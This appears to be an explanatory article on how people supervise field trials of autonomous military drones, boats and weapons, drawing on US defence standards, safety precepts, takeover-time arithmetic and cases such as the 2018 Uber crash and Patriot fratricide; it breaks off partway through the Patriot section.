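# Human supervision in field trials of autonomous military systems

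## What a field trial is and who supervises it

A field trial tests a system outdoors or at sea rather than in simulation or on a laboratory bench. Armed forces hold such trials for drones, ground vehicles, boats and weapons whose software steers, searches or aims without continuous human control. Each trial needs people who watch the machine and people who can stop it, and these may be different people. Their number, location and controls depend partly on how the service plans to use the system and partly on how much people currently trust it.

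### One trial, five people

An invented example shows the usual roles, though titles and powers differ from range to range. A navy is testing an uncrewed patrol boat, armed with an unloaded gun, on a coastal range. Its software has to patrol a stretch of water, identify a towed raft as the target and point the gun at it. In service, one operator ashore will watch the boat and be able to call it off, but the trial involves five people.

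| Person | Position and view | What this person can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Control van ashore; sees the boat's cameras, map and status messages | Can pause the mission or steer by hand, as long as the data link holds |
| Safety operator | Chase boat 200 metres astern; sees the patrol boat and the water around it | Can cut the engine over a separate radio, but cannot steer |
| Range safety officer | Range control room; sees radar and hears radio traffic for the whole range | Can order everyone to cease and can close the range, but has no control on the boat itself |
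| Test director | Control van; sees the test plan, the incoming data and everyone's reports | Can hold, repeat or end a run by giving an order |
| Independent observer | Control van; sees a copy of the operator's screen and gets the logs afterwards | Nothing |

Twenty minutes into the run, a fishing boat strays across the range boundary. The range safety officer sees it on radar and calls a halt, and the safety operator cuts the patrol boat's engine. A minute earlier, the software had marked the fishing boat as a target. The observer recorded the marker, but the operator was busy with a fuel warning and missed it. The run ended safely, but the operator, the only one of them who will supervise the patrol boat in service, played no part in stopping it.

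### Four kinds of trial

Developmental tests help the people building a system find faults and measure the design against its requirements. The contractor usually runs the early tests, and government testers run the later ones. Autonomy makes this work harder, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises the department's own test teams. Once the operator no longer has continuous control, much of the responsibility for safety passes from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Testers may also have to start before anyone fully understands the hazards.

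Operational tests show whether a unit can do its job with the system. An operational test agency, the body a military service designates for this purpose, plans and runs them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires the agency to determine an autonomous system's effectiveness (whether it accomplishes its mission), suitability (whether the people who get it can use it and keep it running) and, where they apply, survivability and lethality. The agency evaluates the human and the machine together, measuring how quickly the system responds, how often it does something nobody intended and how usable its interface is. The operator's lapse over the fuel warning would therefore be a finding about the system in an operational test, though the report on a developmental test of the steering software might omit it.

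Experiments and demonstrations are less formal, and a laboratory, a programme office or a company may run them. The Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, a guide to one of the Pentagon's faster purchasing routes, defines a demonstration as a check on whether a prototype can do what it was developed to do, and an experiment as the use of a prototype to test a hypothesis. The Department of Defense guidebook treats experimentation as discovery and explicitly not as certification. It allows the team to write objectives that begin "Explore the …" and to revise its criteria partway through, and it advises the team to accept and document a higher technical risk. An experiment can therefore be successful even if the boat being tested runs aground. A successful demonstration shows only that the system did the task at least once, in conditions that the organisers may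 have picked.

Neither one replaces formal testing. If a prototype moves into a major acquisition programme, the requirements for developmental and operational tests still apply. Some accelerated projects, though, have no formal test programme and may rely only on experiments.

The boundaries between test stages are also becoming less distinct by design. The guidebook recommends a continuum of overlapping tests instead of separate stages, and under the Department of Defense manual an operational test agency should use all relevant data, including data from the contractor's own tests. This saves time and money. But it also means that a run made with a safety operator following close behind can be used as evidence about a boat that will have no safety operator, so anyone who reads that evidence needs to know who was present during the run.

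### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and identify candidate targets, rank them and time the shot, provided the operator decides which ones to engage.

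Here, a "specific target group" means a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and not every tank of a certain model. An operator who sends a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model in a certain area has therefore not selected a specific group, so a weapon that finds and attacks those tanks by itself is autonomous.

An autonomous weapon is still classed as autonomous when a human supervises it. The directive has a subclass for operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which are designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The invented patrol boat would belong there if it could choose a target and fire without an operator's approval. A "fire and forget" missile, however, counts as semi-autonomous if the procedures for its use make it likely that its seeker will find only the target the operator chose. The operator may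 well be unable to call that missile back, so a semi-autonomous weapon can leave a human with less power after launch than a supervised autonomous one does, despite what the names suggest.

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms. A survey boat falls outside it however independently it behaves, although the guidebook advises testers to apply the same principles to every autonomous system. A trial also does not count as "fielding", which under the directive means making a weapon available for operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. (Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.)

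### In, on and out of the loop

The directive classifies weapons by how their makers designed them. To describe what a human is doing while a system runs, the Pentagon uses another set of terms, which the Department of Defense guidebook defines for testers:

- **Human in the loop:** the system recommends an action and a human must approve or reject it. The guidebook's glossary also puts remote pilots here, since the vehicle cannot do its job without their judgement.
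- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a human monitors it and intervenes when something looks wrong. The glossary's example is a person watching a fleet of warehouse robots who can shut them down.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system runs and decides without human oversight or intervention.

The guidebook defines "out of the loop" in two ways, which can conflict in a trial. In the main text, an out-of-the-loop system operates without oversight, while in the glossary it does not *require* oversight. If a chase boat with a cut-off follows a boat designed to run alone, a human is on the loop by the main text's definition, but the boat is still out of the loop by the glossary's. Both descriptions are fair, so a trial report that gives only one will mislead some readers.

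A machine's level can also change as it operates. The guidebook describes a driverless ground vehicle that navigates clear roads with no oversight. When it detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over, stops and signals a control room. A remote operator drives it through the single open lane, and it resumes driving itself after the roadworks. The human goes from out of the loop to in it and out again within a few minutes. Levels can also differ between tasks at the same time. The patrol boat might steer without approval but need the operator's approval to fire its gun.

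The label "human on the loop" therefore describes only one task or one phase of a mission. Testers have to cover each level the design allows and the changes between levels. The guidebook singles out the change from out of the loop to in the loop at a critical time, because the system's trustworthiness can depend on it. That seems right, since an operator who has had nothing to do for an hour and suddenly has to understand where the vehicle is and why it has stopped has a harder task than one who was steering all along. A trial that starts with the operator alert and briefed will make the handover look easier than it is.

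### Supervision that belongs to the product, and supervision that belongs to the trial

The patrol boat had two kinds of supervisor. The operator ashore provided what can be called operational supervision, because the navy intends to have an operator at that console when the boat is in service. The safety operator and the range safety officer provided test supervision, because they were there only for the trial. A phrase such as "a human could intervene at any time" may refer to either kind, so a public account of a trial that uses one tells the reader very little unless it specifies which human could intervene and whether that role will remain when the system is in service.

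Sometimes a trial has exactly the supervision that the system will have in service. Suppose testers want to know how well the driverless vehicle hands over control at roadworks to its remote operator, who is already part of the design. If they run the test on a closed road with that operator, the same screens as in service and nobody else able to take control, the vehicle and operator must manage without extra help.

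More often, probably, the trial has more controls than the fielded system will. The guidebook recommends that testers build a separate interface for themselves, which can let them feed the system altered sensor readings, inject software faults, override its control algorithms or take manual control. It may also include emergency stop buttons and interlocks. A team may add runtime assurance, a simpler monitor that takes over automatically near a safety limit. This is also a trial-only control unless the fielded system keeps it. All of these controls are sensible, particularly when immature software is running near people or expensive equipment, but each use of them removes some information. When the safety operator cut the patrol boat's engine, testers could no longer find out whether the operator would have caught the mistake thirty seconds later, or whether the software would have corrected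 itself.

A trial can also involve less supervision than the system will have in service. The guidebook calls for testers to check fail-safe mechanisms in cases where the design relies on a human to intervene and the human does not. A team might cut the data link, or ask the operator to ignore an alarm, and watch whether the vehicle stops. On an empty range, where nobody could be hurt, they could also leave out the safety operator, and the vehicle would then have less supervision than it will ever have in use. If they keep the safety operator in reserve, the trial has less operational supervision than service but more test supervision. A single scale from "supervised" to "unsupervised" cannot show both differences, so it makes sense to record the two kinds of supervision separately.

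### Being present and being able to stop it

Of the five people at the hypothetical trial, the observer had the best information at the decisive moment but could not act on it. To supervise a system, a person needs some view of what it is doing, a control or an order that will stop it, and enough time for the stop to matter. The Department of Defense directive includes the last condition in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which requires that operators be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs.

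Distance alone does not determine who supervises the boat, since a remote operator fifty kilometres away with a working cut-off and a good picture of the situation does, while an engineer on board with a laptop but no stop control does not. The range safety officer is an intermediate case, with the authority to order a stop but no switch. Someone else must hear the order and act on it, and that delay weakens the officer's supervision.

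US law on operational tests provides for observers to be present without giving them control. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's senior official for such tests, is independent of the officials who buy weapons. Under the 2021 text of the statute on Justia, the Director may require observers to attend both the preparation for an operational test and the test itself. These observers do not answer to the programme, which is useful because a developer's own staff might have left the target marker out of their notes. The provision does not cover stopping a run, so whether an observer can do so depends on what the people in charge of the particular trial have agreed.

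The right covers only operational tests, and GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* limits the Director's role in developmental testing to giving advice. This matters for autonomy because software usually goes outdoors for the first time in developmental trials, where the provision does not guarantee an outside observer.

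## How a programme sets the level of supervision for a test

In a developmental trial, the programme office (the team that manages the system's development) usually proposes who will watch the machine and what those people can stop. A good proposal starts with what could go wrong and treats supervision as one of several protections against it. In the United States, most of the method comes from the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E. The standard covers both testing and service use, and its basic process is mandatory when a contract requires the standard.

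The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the 2012 text with amendments called Change 1. A standards catalogue still listed it as active and most current in June 2026. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces the amendments to a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a way to abort after launch. Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm, put civilian-harm requirements among those a programme has to identify, and made some minor edits. None of the changes Hales lists affects the severity or software categories. A working group was also looking for gaps in the standard, which could lead to a new edition, 882F.

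For a single trial, the programme describes the system and the range, lists the hazards, rates them, chooses protections, finds someone to accept the remaining risk, and holds a readiness review, roughly in that order.

### A drone on a closed range

In this invented example, an army wants to test a drone that flies at 25 metres a second, searches an area for military trucks, chooses one, drops a two-kilogram payload on it and flies home. In service, one operator several kilometres away will watch the drone and be able to call it off, but will not approve each drop.

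The range is closed to the public. Its target area is a square, one kilometre on each side, containing three scrapped trucks. The range's nearest boundary is five kilometres from the centre of the square, and the crew works from a hut three kilometres from the centre. The drone flies 150 metres above the ground and carries enough fuel for ten minutes. The army plans to fly it first with an inert payload (a dummy of the same weight) and later with a live one.

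The description has to include the exact hardware and software, because the standard separates the risk of a trial from the risk of the system in general. It defines "event risk" as the risk from a hazard for a specified configuration during a specified event, such as a developmental test or a demonstration. One system may need several event risk assessments over its life, each with its own acceptance. If the developer loads new target-recognition software the night before the flight, the team has a new configuration to assess. The US Army makes a similar distinction when it releases equipment. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, lists release for demonstration and testing separately from release for training.

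### Hazards, severity and probability

A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, which the standard calls a "mishap". Teams usually have existing examples to work from. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists five example mishaps: abnormal operation, inadvertent release of a weapon, an attack on an unintended target, damage to the system from its own weapon, and collision. Working from these, a team testing the range drone might note that it could leave the range, mistake the crew's own vehicle for a target, drop its payload while someone is loading it, or return with a payload that should have detonated.

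The team then rates how bad each mishap could be. The standard has four severity categories, and the worst plausible consequence of any kind sets the category. (It also has environmental criteria, which the table leaves out.)

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
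| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

Probability has five working levels, from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A sixth level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard no longer exists, which training and warnings cannot achieve. Severity and probability together give a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A Catastrophic mishap is High risk if its probability is Occasional or higher, Serious if it is Remote and Medium if it is Improbable. As long as the range drone could kill someone, the lowest risk level its team can get for that hazard is therefore Medium.

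Using an inert payload lowers the probability of a death, but the severity is still Catastrophic. A two-kilogram dummy falling from 150 metres reaches nearly 200 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance, and would probably kill anyone it hit. The probability is lower because a person would have to be directly underneath the dummy, whereas a live payload can kill at a distance.

### Protections, and where a supervisor ranks among them

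The standard ranks protections in order of preference. The first choice is a design that removes the hazard, and the second is a design change that makes the mishap less likely or less severe. Engineered features that interrupt the mishap as it develops come third, warning devices fourth, and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment last. Programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards.

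The ranking does not include safety operators. But an operator who watches a screen and presses a button when something looks wrong depends on a warning, a procedure and training, which are the least effective protections in the ranking. The radio that brings the drone down is an engineered feature, but it only works if the operator uses it in time. A programme that relies on the safety operator to handle every serious hazard is therefore using weak protections, even if the operator is excellent.

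Several substitutes can reduce the need for close supervision, and the range drone's numbers show how far each one goes.

A fuel limit is simple and hard to defeat, but it does not replace a way of stopping the drone. Ten minutes of fuel takes the drone 15 kilometres in still air, and the boundary is only five kilometres from the centre of the target area. To keep a runaway drone inside the range by fuel alone, the crew would have to make sure it had no more than 200 seconds' worth left over the target, which leaves hardly any time to search and fly home. The army can still use the fuel limit to work out how large an area a runaway could reach, which is useful for warning neighbours.

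A geofence is a boundary in software or in a separate device that triggers a response when the vehicle crosses it. If the team sets one 500 metres inside the edge of the range, the drone takes 20 seconds to reach the edge. The response matters as much as the position. If it only cuts the engine, a drone that glides ten metres forward for every metre it drops would travel 1.5 kilometres from a height of 150 metres and land one kilometre outside the range. A device that makes the drone fall immediately would bring it down within about 140 metres. The geofence also needs a source of position data that keeps working if the drone's own navigation fails.

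An empty range is the strongest substitute for supervision, though it does not fit neatly into the ranking. Closing a road is a procedure, but once the road is closed and somebody has checked that nobody is there, no supervisor has to notice anything in time to save a life. This protection depends on how reliable the check is. If a fishing boat or a walker strays in, the supervisor becomes essential again, probably when they are not expecting it.

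### How closely to check the software

An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick from the record of similar valves. Software is mostly written for one application, and the Department of Defense standard warns that historical data cannot give the probability that a single software function will fail. So the standard replaces probability with a measure of how much control the software has, in five categories:

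1. **Autonomous:** the software controls hardware that could cause harm, and nothing can be counted on to detect a fault and step in before the mishap.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. This category also includes displays that require an operator to act immediately.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** the software issues a command that a person or another controller must complete, and independent, redundant safeguards cover each hazardous condition. Software that informs critical decisions also belongs here if it has similar backup.
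4. **Influential:** the software gives an operator safety-related information, but no mishap follows if the operator does nothing.
5. **No safety impact:** the software neither controls such hardware nor supplies safety-related information.

The team combines the control category with the severity of the mishap to get a criticality index. This index determines how thoroughly the team must examine the software, with 1 requiring the most thorough examination.

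| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software in depth for safety. At index 2 it can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis too. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing. A programme can go ahead without finishing this work, but it must record the gap as a risk. Unfinished work at index 1 is recorded as a High contribution to risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the missing analysis or prepare a formal case for someone to accept a High risk.

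The safety standard and Directive 3000.09 use "autonomous" differently. Under the directive, the range drone would be an autonomous weapon however many people are watching it. Under the safety standard, the drone's software is in category 1 if nothing can stop a bad drop in time and in category 2 if an independent cut-off can. A control that exists only for the trial can therefore change how the programme rates its software.

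Where the worst outcome is Critical, adding a reliable cut-off moves the software from index 1 to index 2, and the programme no longer has to analyse the code. Where the worst outcome is a death, the software stays at index 1 with or without the cut-off, so the programme must still analyse the code. That seems sensible, but for the drone's target recognition the analysis may reveal less than the programme hopes. If the software uses a trained neural network, its choice of targets depends on numerical weights acquired in training, so an engineer who reads the code will learn little about which objects the software will identify as a truck.

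*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on using a car industry safety standard in military projects, criticises MIL-STD-882E for giving little detail on which protections suit which level of risk. Two teams could therefore follow it correctly and still assign different numbers of people to supervise the same test.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Before a trial exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, someone with the right authority must accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense standard, the department's acquisition instructions determine who has that authority. In general, a programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks, but only more senior acquisition officials can accept Serious and High risks.

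For Serious and High risks, a "user representative" of equivalent rank must also formally agree. When the system is about to enter service, this person represents its future users. For a trial, the representative is the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment at risk, which for the range drone might be the command that owns the range. This arrangement represents the people who could be hurt during the trial, but not the soldiers who will later depend on its findings.

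Other safety standards do not always require approval before people are exposed to a hazard. Hales reports that the working group identified 31 civilian standards and found only one, from the engineering body SAE International, that might have replaced MIL-STD-882E. The group rejected it, partly because it lacked this requirement. American practice does overlap somewhat with practice abroad. MIL-STD-882E refers programmes to NATO guidance on software in munitions, and in 2023 the International Electrotechnical Commission told the working group about its own system-safety standard for complex defence systems.

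A readiness review is the last formal check before the test. MIL-STD-882E lists the Test Readiness Review among the meetings at which the contractor reports on the status of hazards. It also requires the programme to verify, by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection, that each protection is in place and works. For the range drone, the reviewers would want to know whether the software on the aircraft is the version the team assessed, whether anyone has tried the cut-off radio at the far edge of the range, and who has signed for the remaining risk. They should also settle who can stop the flight and on what grounds, because a crew that has to debate this during the flight loses most of the time it has to act.

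### What the unmanned systems guides require

MIL-STD-882E applies to any military system. For uncrewed systems, the Pentagon has added two sets of safety "precepts", which are goals for a design or procedure that leave open how to meet them. The *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) contains 30 precepts, and the 2021 guide contains 36. Neither guide is binding, but under the 2021 guide programmes should document any deviation with engineering reasons, and the risk acceptance authority should approve the added risk.

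| Subject | 2007 guide | 2021 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An authorised person or control element can abort operations and return the system to a safe state, if possible | The operator can take control or abort the mission, where appropriate and feasible; one operator keeps control during a handover |
| Safe states | Treat the system as unsafe until someone verifies a safe state | The same; a safety-significant failure sends the system to a preconfigured safe state |
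| Arming | Load or energise weapons as late as possible; isolate their power until late in the sequence | Load and energise weapons as late as possible; prevent unintended release |
| Firing | At least two independent, validated messages in the right order | Human consent, or consent from an authorised controller under criteria that the operator has set or verified |
| Loss of link | Move to a predetermined and expected state | No separate precept |
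| Learning | No separate precept | The operator can switch learning off; new behaviour must not affect safety functions until someone validates it |

The change in the firing rule matters most for an autonomous weapon. Under the 2007 precept, each of the two messages had to come from a separate action by an authorised controller, and at least one had to come from outside the platform that launched the weapon. The controller could be a machine, but a drone could not fire entirely by itself. The 2021 guide also lets the controller be software, provided a human has set or checked the conditions beforehand. A separate precept limits the system to targets that an authorised human has defined in advance. The human can therefore decide well before the shot, which suits a drone that searches for trucks out of contact with its operator. It also makes safety depend much more on how well someone wrote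 those conditions.

Loss of link is less prominent in the 2021 guide than in the 2007 guide. The 2021 guide still names lost communications as a safety concern, and its precept on safe states would apply if the loss counted as a safety-significant failure. A team could argue that it does not count as one for a drone that is supposed to work out of contact. The 2007 rule seems better for a test range, because the crew needs to know in advance what the drone will do if the link is lost. The 2007 guide also had a precept on compatibility with the test range, which has no separate equivalent in the 2021 list.

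The guide's 2021 additions mostly concern software that makes decisions or learns. The operator should know when autonomous behaviours are running, at every phase of the mission. The guide also introduces the "deterministic checkpoint", a point at which a person or a separately verified program reviews the software's planned action and can reject it. According to the guide, if the software keeps learning after testers have validated it, the changes cancel the validation. A trial team therefore has to freeze the software before the flight, because otherwise it may change during the flight.

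Many of these ideas had little official backing in 2007. The first guide compared its precepts with more than 115 policy documents, standards and best practices. Twelve precepts appeared in neither department-wide nor service policy, including the ability to abort, the late loading of weapons and the two-message rule for firing.

### Building up to a live payload

Testers usually take a build-up approach, adding danger in steps towards the trial they most want to run and moving on only when the results of one step support the next. Each step changes what a supervisor must be able to stop.

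The range drone might begin in simulation, where the software can attack the crew's hut repeatedly without hurting anyone. Simulation exposes crude mistakes but reproduces dust, glare and radio interference poorly, so the next step would be to test the software outdoors on a surrogate vehicle. A piloted light aircraft could carry the drone's camera and computer over the target area while the software names the truck it would attack. The pilot flies throughout, and the software controls nothing. This supervision is very close, but it hardly affects the choice of target, which is what the team is testing, because the software still makes that choice without help. However, the aircraft flies at a different speed and vibrates differently from the drone, so not all the results will apply to the drone.

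Next the drone itself flies with the payload bolted on, then with an inert payload it can drop, and finally with a live one. Ideally each step changes only one thing. If the army introduced a live payload and new recognition software on the same day, it would struggle to identify the cause of a miss, and the earlier flights would be weaker evidence of the risk.

Adding more drones is another step, even if each one has already flown safely alone. Two drones can collide or choose the same truck, and the supervisor has to divide attention between them. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide said that nobody had quantifiable data on how many unmanned systems one person could operate, or on when the information became too much. A cautious team would therefore give each drone its own safety operator at first, even though the army might want one person to supervise four in service.

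### The inert flight and the live flight

The ratings below are judgements about an invented system, and another team could defend different ones.

For the inert flight, the team clears everyone from the target area and the kilometre around it. The loading crew fits the payload with the power off and leaves before anyone switches it on. A separate device supplies power to the release mechanism only when the drone is inside the target area. The operator in the hut watches and can call the drone off, as they could in service. A safety operator beside them can bring it down by a separate radio, and the geofence can bring it down automatically. Inside the target area, the drone selects a truck and drops the payload without the operator's approval.

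In flight, the drone could kill someone only if it left the target area, neither the release device nor the geofence stopped it, and it then hit one of very few people. The team rates the hazard Catastrophic and Improbable, which makes it a Medium risk. It has too little data to prove that the probability is less than one in a million, so the rating depends on the distances and on the independence of the protections. If the release device and the geofence share a single satellite receiver, they are not independent and the rating is not justified.

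A live payload brings new hazards. Armourers have to handle explosives next to the aircraft, a payload that fails to explode remains dangerous on the ground, and a drone that returns without dropping its payload endangers the crew. The team now rates a death as Remote, which makes it a Serious risk, and the user representative has to agree. The team also adds two human decisions. One person in the hut arms the payload by radio once the drone is over the target area, and the operator checks the picture of the chosen truck and approves or refuses the drop. If the link fails, the payload stays unarmed or returns to a safe condition, and the drone circles over an empty part of the range until its fuel runs low, when the cut-off brings it down there.

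| | Inert flight | Live flight |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the drop | The software | The software proposes, the operator approves |
| Operator's position | On the loop | In the loop |
| Risk of a death, with protections | Medium | Serious |
| Software control category | 2 | 3 |
| Criticality index | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the standard's method gives the live flight a less demanding software check even though that flight is more dangerous. A person has to complete the command in the live flight, and if redundant safeguards also cover every hazardous condition, the software drops to category 3 and the programme can skip the code analysis. A manager who is short of time therefore has an incentive to add a human approval to the trial rather than finish the analysis.

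That may be a good decision for the day, but the army wants a drone that drops live payloads without human approval, and neither flight has tested one. The drone released its payload autonomously only in the inert flight. Testing autonomous release with a live payload would be a new event with its own risk assessment, and the software would go back to index 1.

### Pressure for more supervision, and for less

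The argument for keeping supervisors close is that they notice more. A spotter 500 metres from the target area can hear the engine change pitch, notice a walker behind a hedge and see that the drone is circling the wrong vehicle. The crew in the hut has only what the cameras and the data link provide. According to the 2007 guide, the information needed to understand a system's surroundings grows exponentially once nobody controls it directly. The growth is probably not literally exponential, but the need for information does increase. A distant supervisor needs better displays than a nearby one to make an equally good decision, and early prototypes tend to have poor displays.

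The case against is that the drone could cover those 500 metres in 20 seconds. A person who is there to prevent an accident becomes someone the accident could hurt, and the risk rating gets worse with every spotter the team adds. Armoured shelters and extra cameras on masts ease the problem at some cost. Moving everyone to the hut solves it more cheaply, but the cut-off then has to work over three kilometres of radio, and the crew has to trust a picture that may be late or misleading. (How quickly people can react to such a picture is a separate problem.)

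Close supervision can also make a test less realistic. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide calls for test procedures that reproduce the operating environment, and for testers to evaluate what operators understand of the situation under realistic scenarios. An operator with a safety operator in the next chair, a fresh briefing and a single drone to watch is not working under those conditions. Some operators will concentrate harder because people are observing them, and others will relax because someone else can intervene. In both cases, the trial is a poor measure of how the same person would perform alone in the middle of the night.

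A programme may also add or remove supervisors for reasons that have little to do with hazards. A team that needs a clean result before a budget decision will be tempted to add supervisors who can step in before a mistake becomes visible. A company that wants to advertise autonomy might instead leave out a safety operator whom the hazard analysis would support. Either decision can pass as ordinary engineering judgement, particularly under a standard that leaves much to judgement. A written record that links each supervisor to a particular hazard makes such decisions easier to catch, because a reviewer can ask which hazard a supervisor was there for and what protection replaced a supervisor who was removed.

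## What human supervisors and automatic monitors can stop

If a flight goes wrong, a crew member can bring the range drone down by radio, or a device can stop the flight automatically as the drone approaches a mapped boundary. The crew member spends most of the available time working out that something is wrong. The device reacts in a fraction of a second, but only to conditions an engineer specified beforehand.

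### How long a takeover takes

For a takeover to succeed, a person must notice a problem, understand it and decide to act, and the command must then arrive and work before the harm occurs. These steps mostly happen one after another, so their times add up. The invented figures below assume an alert operator, a clear picture and the drone's usual speed of 25 metres a second.

| Step | Time | Distance flown |
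|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | 2 s | 50 m |
| Understand it and decide | 3 s | 75 m |
| Link delay, picture and command together | 0.5 s | 12.5 m |
| Cut-off takes effect | 1 s | 25 m |
| Total | 6.5 s | 162.5 m |

The drone therefore flies about 163 metres between the start of the fault and the moment the cut-off works. It travels roughly another 140 metres forward as it falls, so it lands about 300 metres from where the fault began. If it crosses a line 500 metres inside the range boundary and the geofence fails to react, the operator has about ten seconds to notice. After that, nobody can bring the drone down inside the range. An operator who is watching the map has plenty of time, but one who has turned round to talk to a colleague may not notice soon enough.

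The operator has less time to stop a bad drop. The payload keeps moving forward as it falls, so the drone has to release it about 140 metres short of the truck, and nobody can call it back after that. To have 6.5 seconds to stop the drop, the operator must see which truck the software has chosen while the drone is still about 300 metres away from it. If the software chooses a target only 200 metres away, the operator has about two and a half seconds, which is barely enough to notice the choice. The army could make the software choose earlier, but the camera's view of the truck is worse from further away, so both the software and the operator would be more likely to make a mistake.

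These figures also apply to favourable conditions. If one takeover in twenty takes 12 seconds, the drone travels 300 metres during that takeover before it starts to fall. A planner should use the slow responses, not the average, to calculate how much empty ground the trial needs.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do after it fails and before a person corrects it. In Scharre's example, a steering wheel and a brake might make a self-driving car safer if the car is moving slowly and the driver is attentive, but at highway speed in dense traffic, with an inattentive driver, they provide only "the illusion of control". Scharre adds that supervisors may learn of a failure only after it has happened, when they can limit further damage but not undo the first mistake. Limiting further damage helps little with the range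 drone, which carries a single payload, but would help a great deal with a drone that carried eight.

The same arithmetic applies to systems that give the operator a veto. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it allows a restricted time for a veto and then acts. A drone that allows four seconds for a veto would be at level six, although its operator needs 6.5 seconds to issue one.

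### Long watches and crowded screens

The two seconds for noticing is the least dependable figure in the table. Hawley and colleagues, drawing on earlier laboratory research, report that even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers often respond by making operators keep a log, but operators can fill it in without thinking about what the entries mean.

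The range drone carries only ten minutes of fuel, so no single flight lasts long enough for the operator's attention to fade. A hundred successful flights with a fresh operator each time could therefore leave the problem undiscovered. To measure it, a team has to keep one person at the console for a whole shift, fill the gaps between flights with simulated ones, and insert faults at times the operator cannot predict.

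The best-documented failure of a safety operator comes from civilian testing. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety operator was in the driver's seat with full controls but was looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

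The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks, supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. It had disabled the car maker's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and that software delayed hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to prevent false alarms. Uber was therefore relying on one person, who had little to do for most of the drive, to notice anything the weakened automatic protections missed. Being on board gave the operator a better view than a remote operator would have, with no link delay, but this did not help while the operator was looking at a phone.

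Operators can also have too much to watch. Cummings describes a simulator for supervising Tactical Tomahawk cruise missiles, which a controller can redirect in flight. One screen shows a map of the missiles and targets with a bar for flight times and fuel, and the other helps the controller decide which missile to send to a new target. In an experiment with this kind of simulator, 42 US Navy personnel redirected missiles to urgent targets while doing secondary tasks. Their performance and their grasp of the situation were significantly worse when they supervised 16 missiles than when they supervised 8 or 12.

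The simulator results do not show that one person can safely supervise 12 drones, because a new target in the simulator is easy to notice, whereas a drone circling the wrong vehicle may look normal until someone checks. If the operator in the hut supervises four range drones and looks at each for five seconds in turn, a fault that appears just after the operator looks away can go unseen for 15 seconds. This increases the total time from 6.5 to 21.5 seconds, or about 540 metres of flight, so the crew loses the comfortable margin it had inside the 500-metre line with one drone.

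Cummings and Mitchell tested how one person supervised several drones with different levels of automated help. When the workload was low, participants worked in fairly similar ways at every level. Trial teams should therefore be cautious about an interface that has passed only under a light workload, because a poor display and a good one can give similar results until the operator is busy.

### Patriot crews and a machine they trusted

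Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, and the operator can also abort a missile in flight. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) counts these as two of 11 engagements. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began studying Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's work on operator vigilance after 2003.

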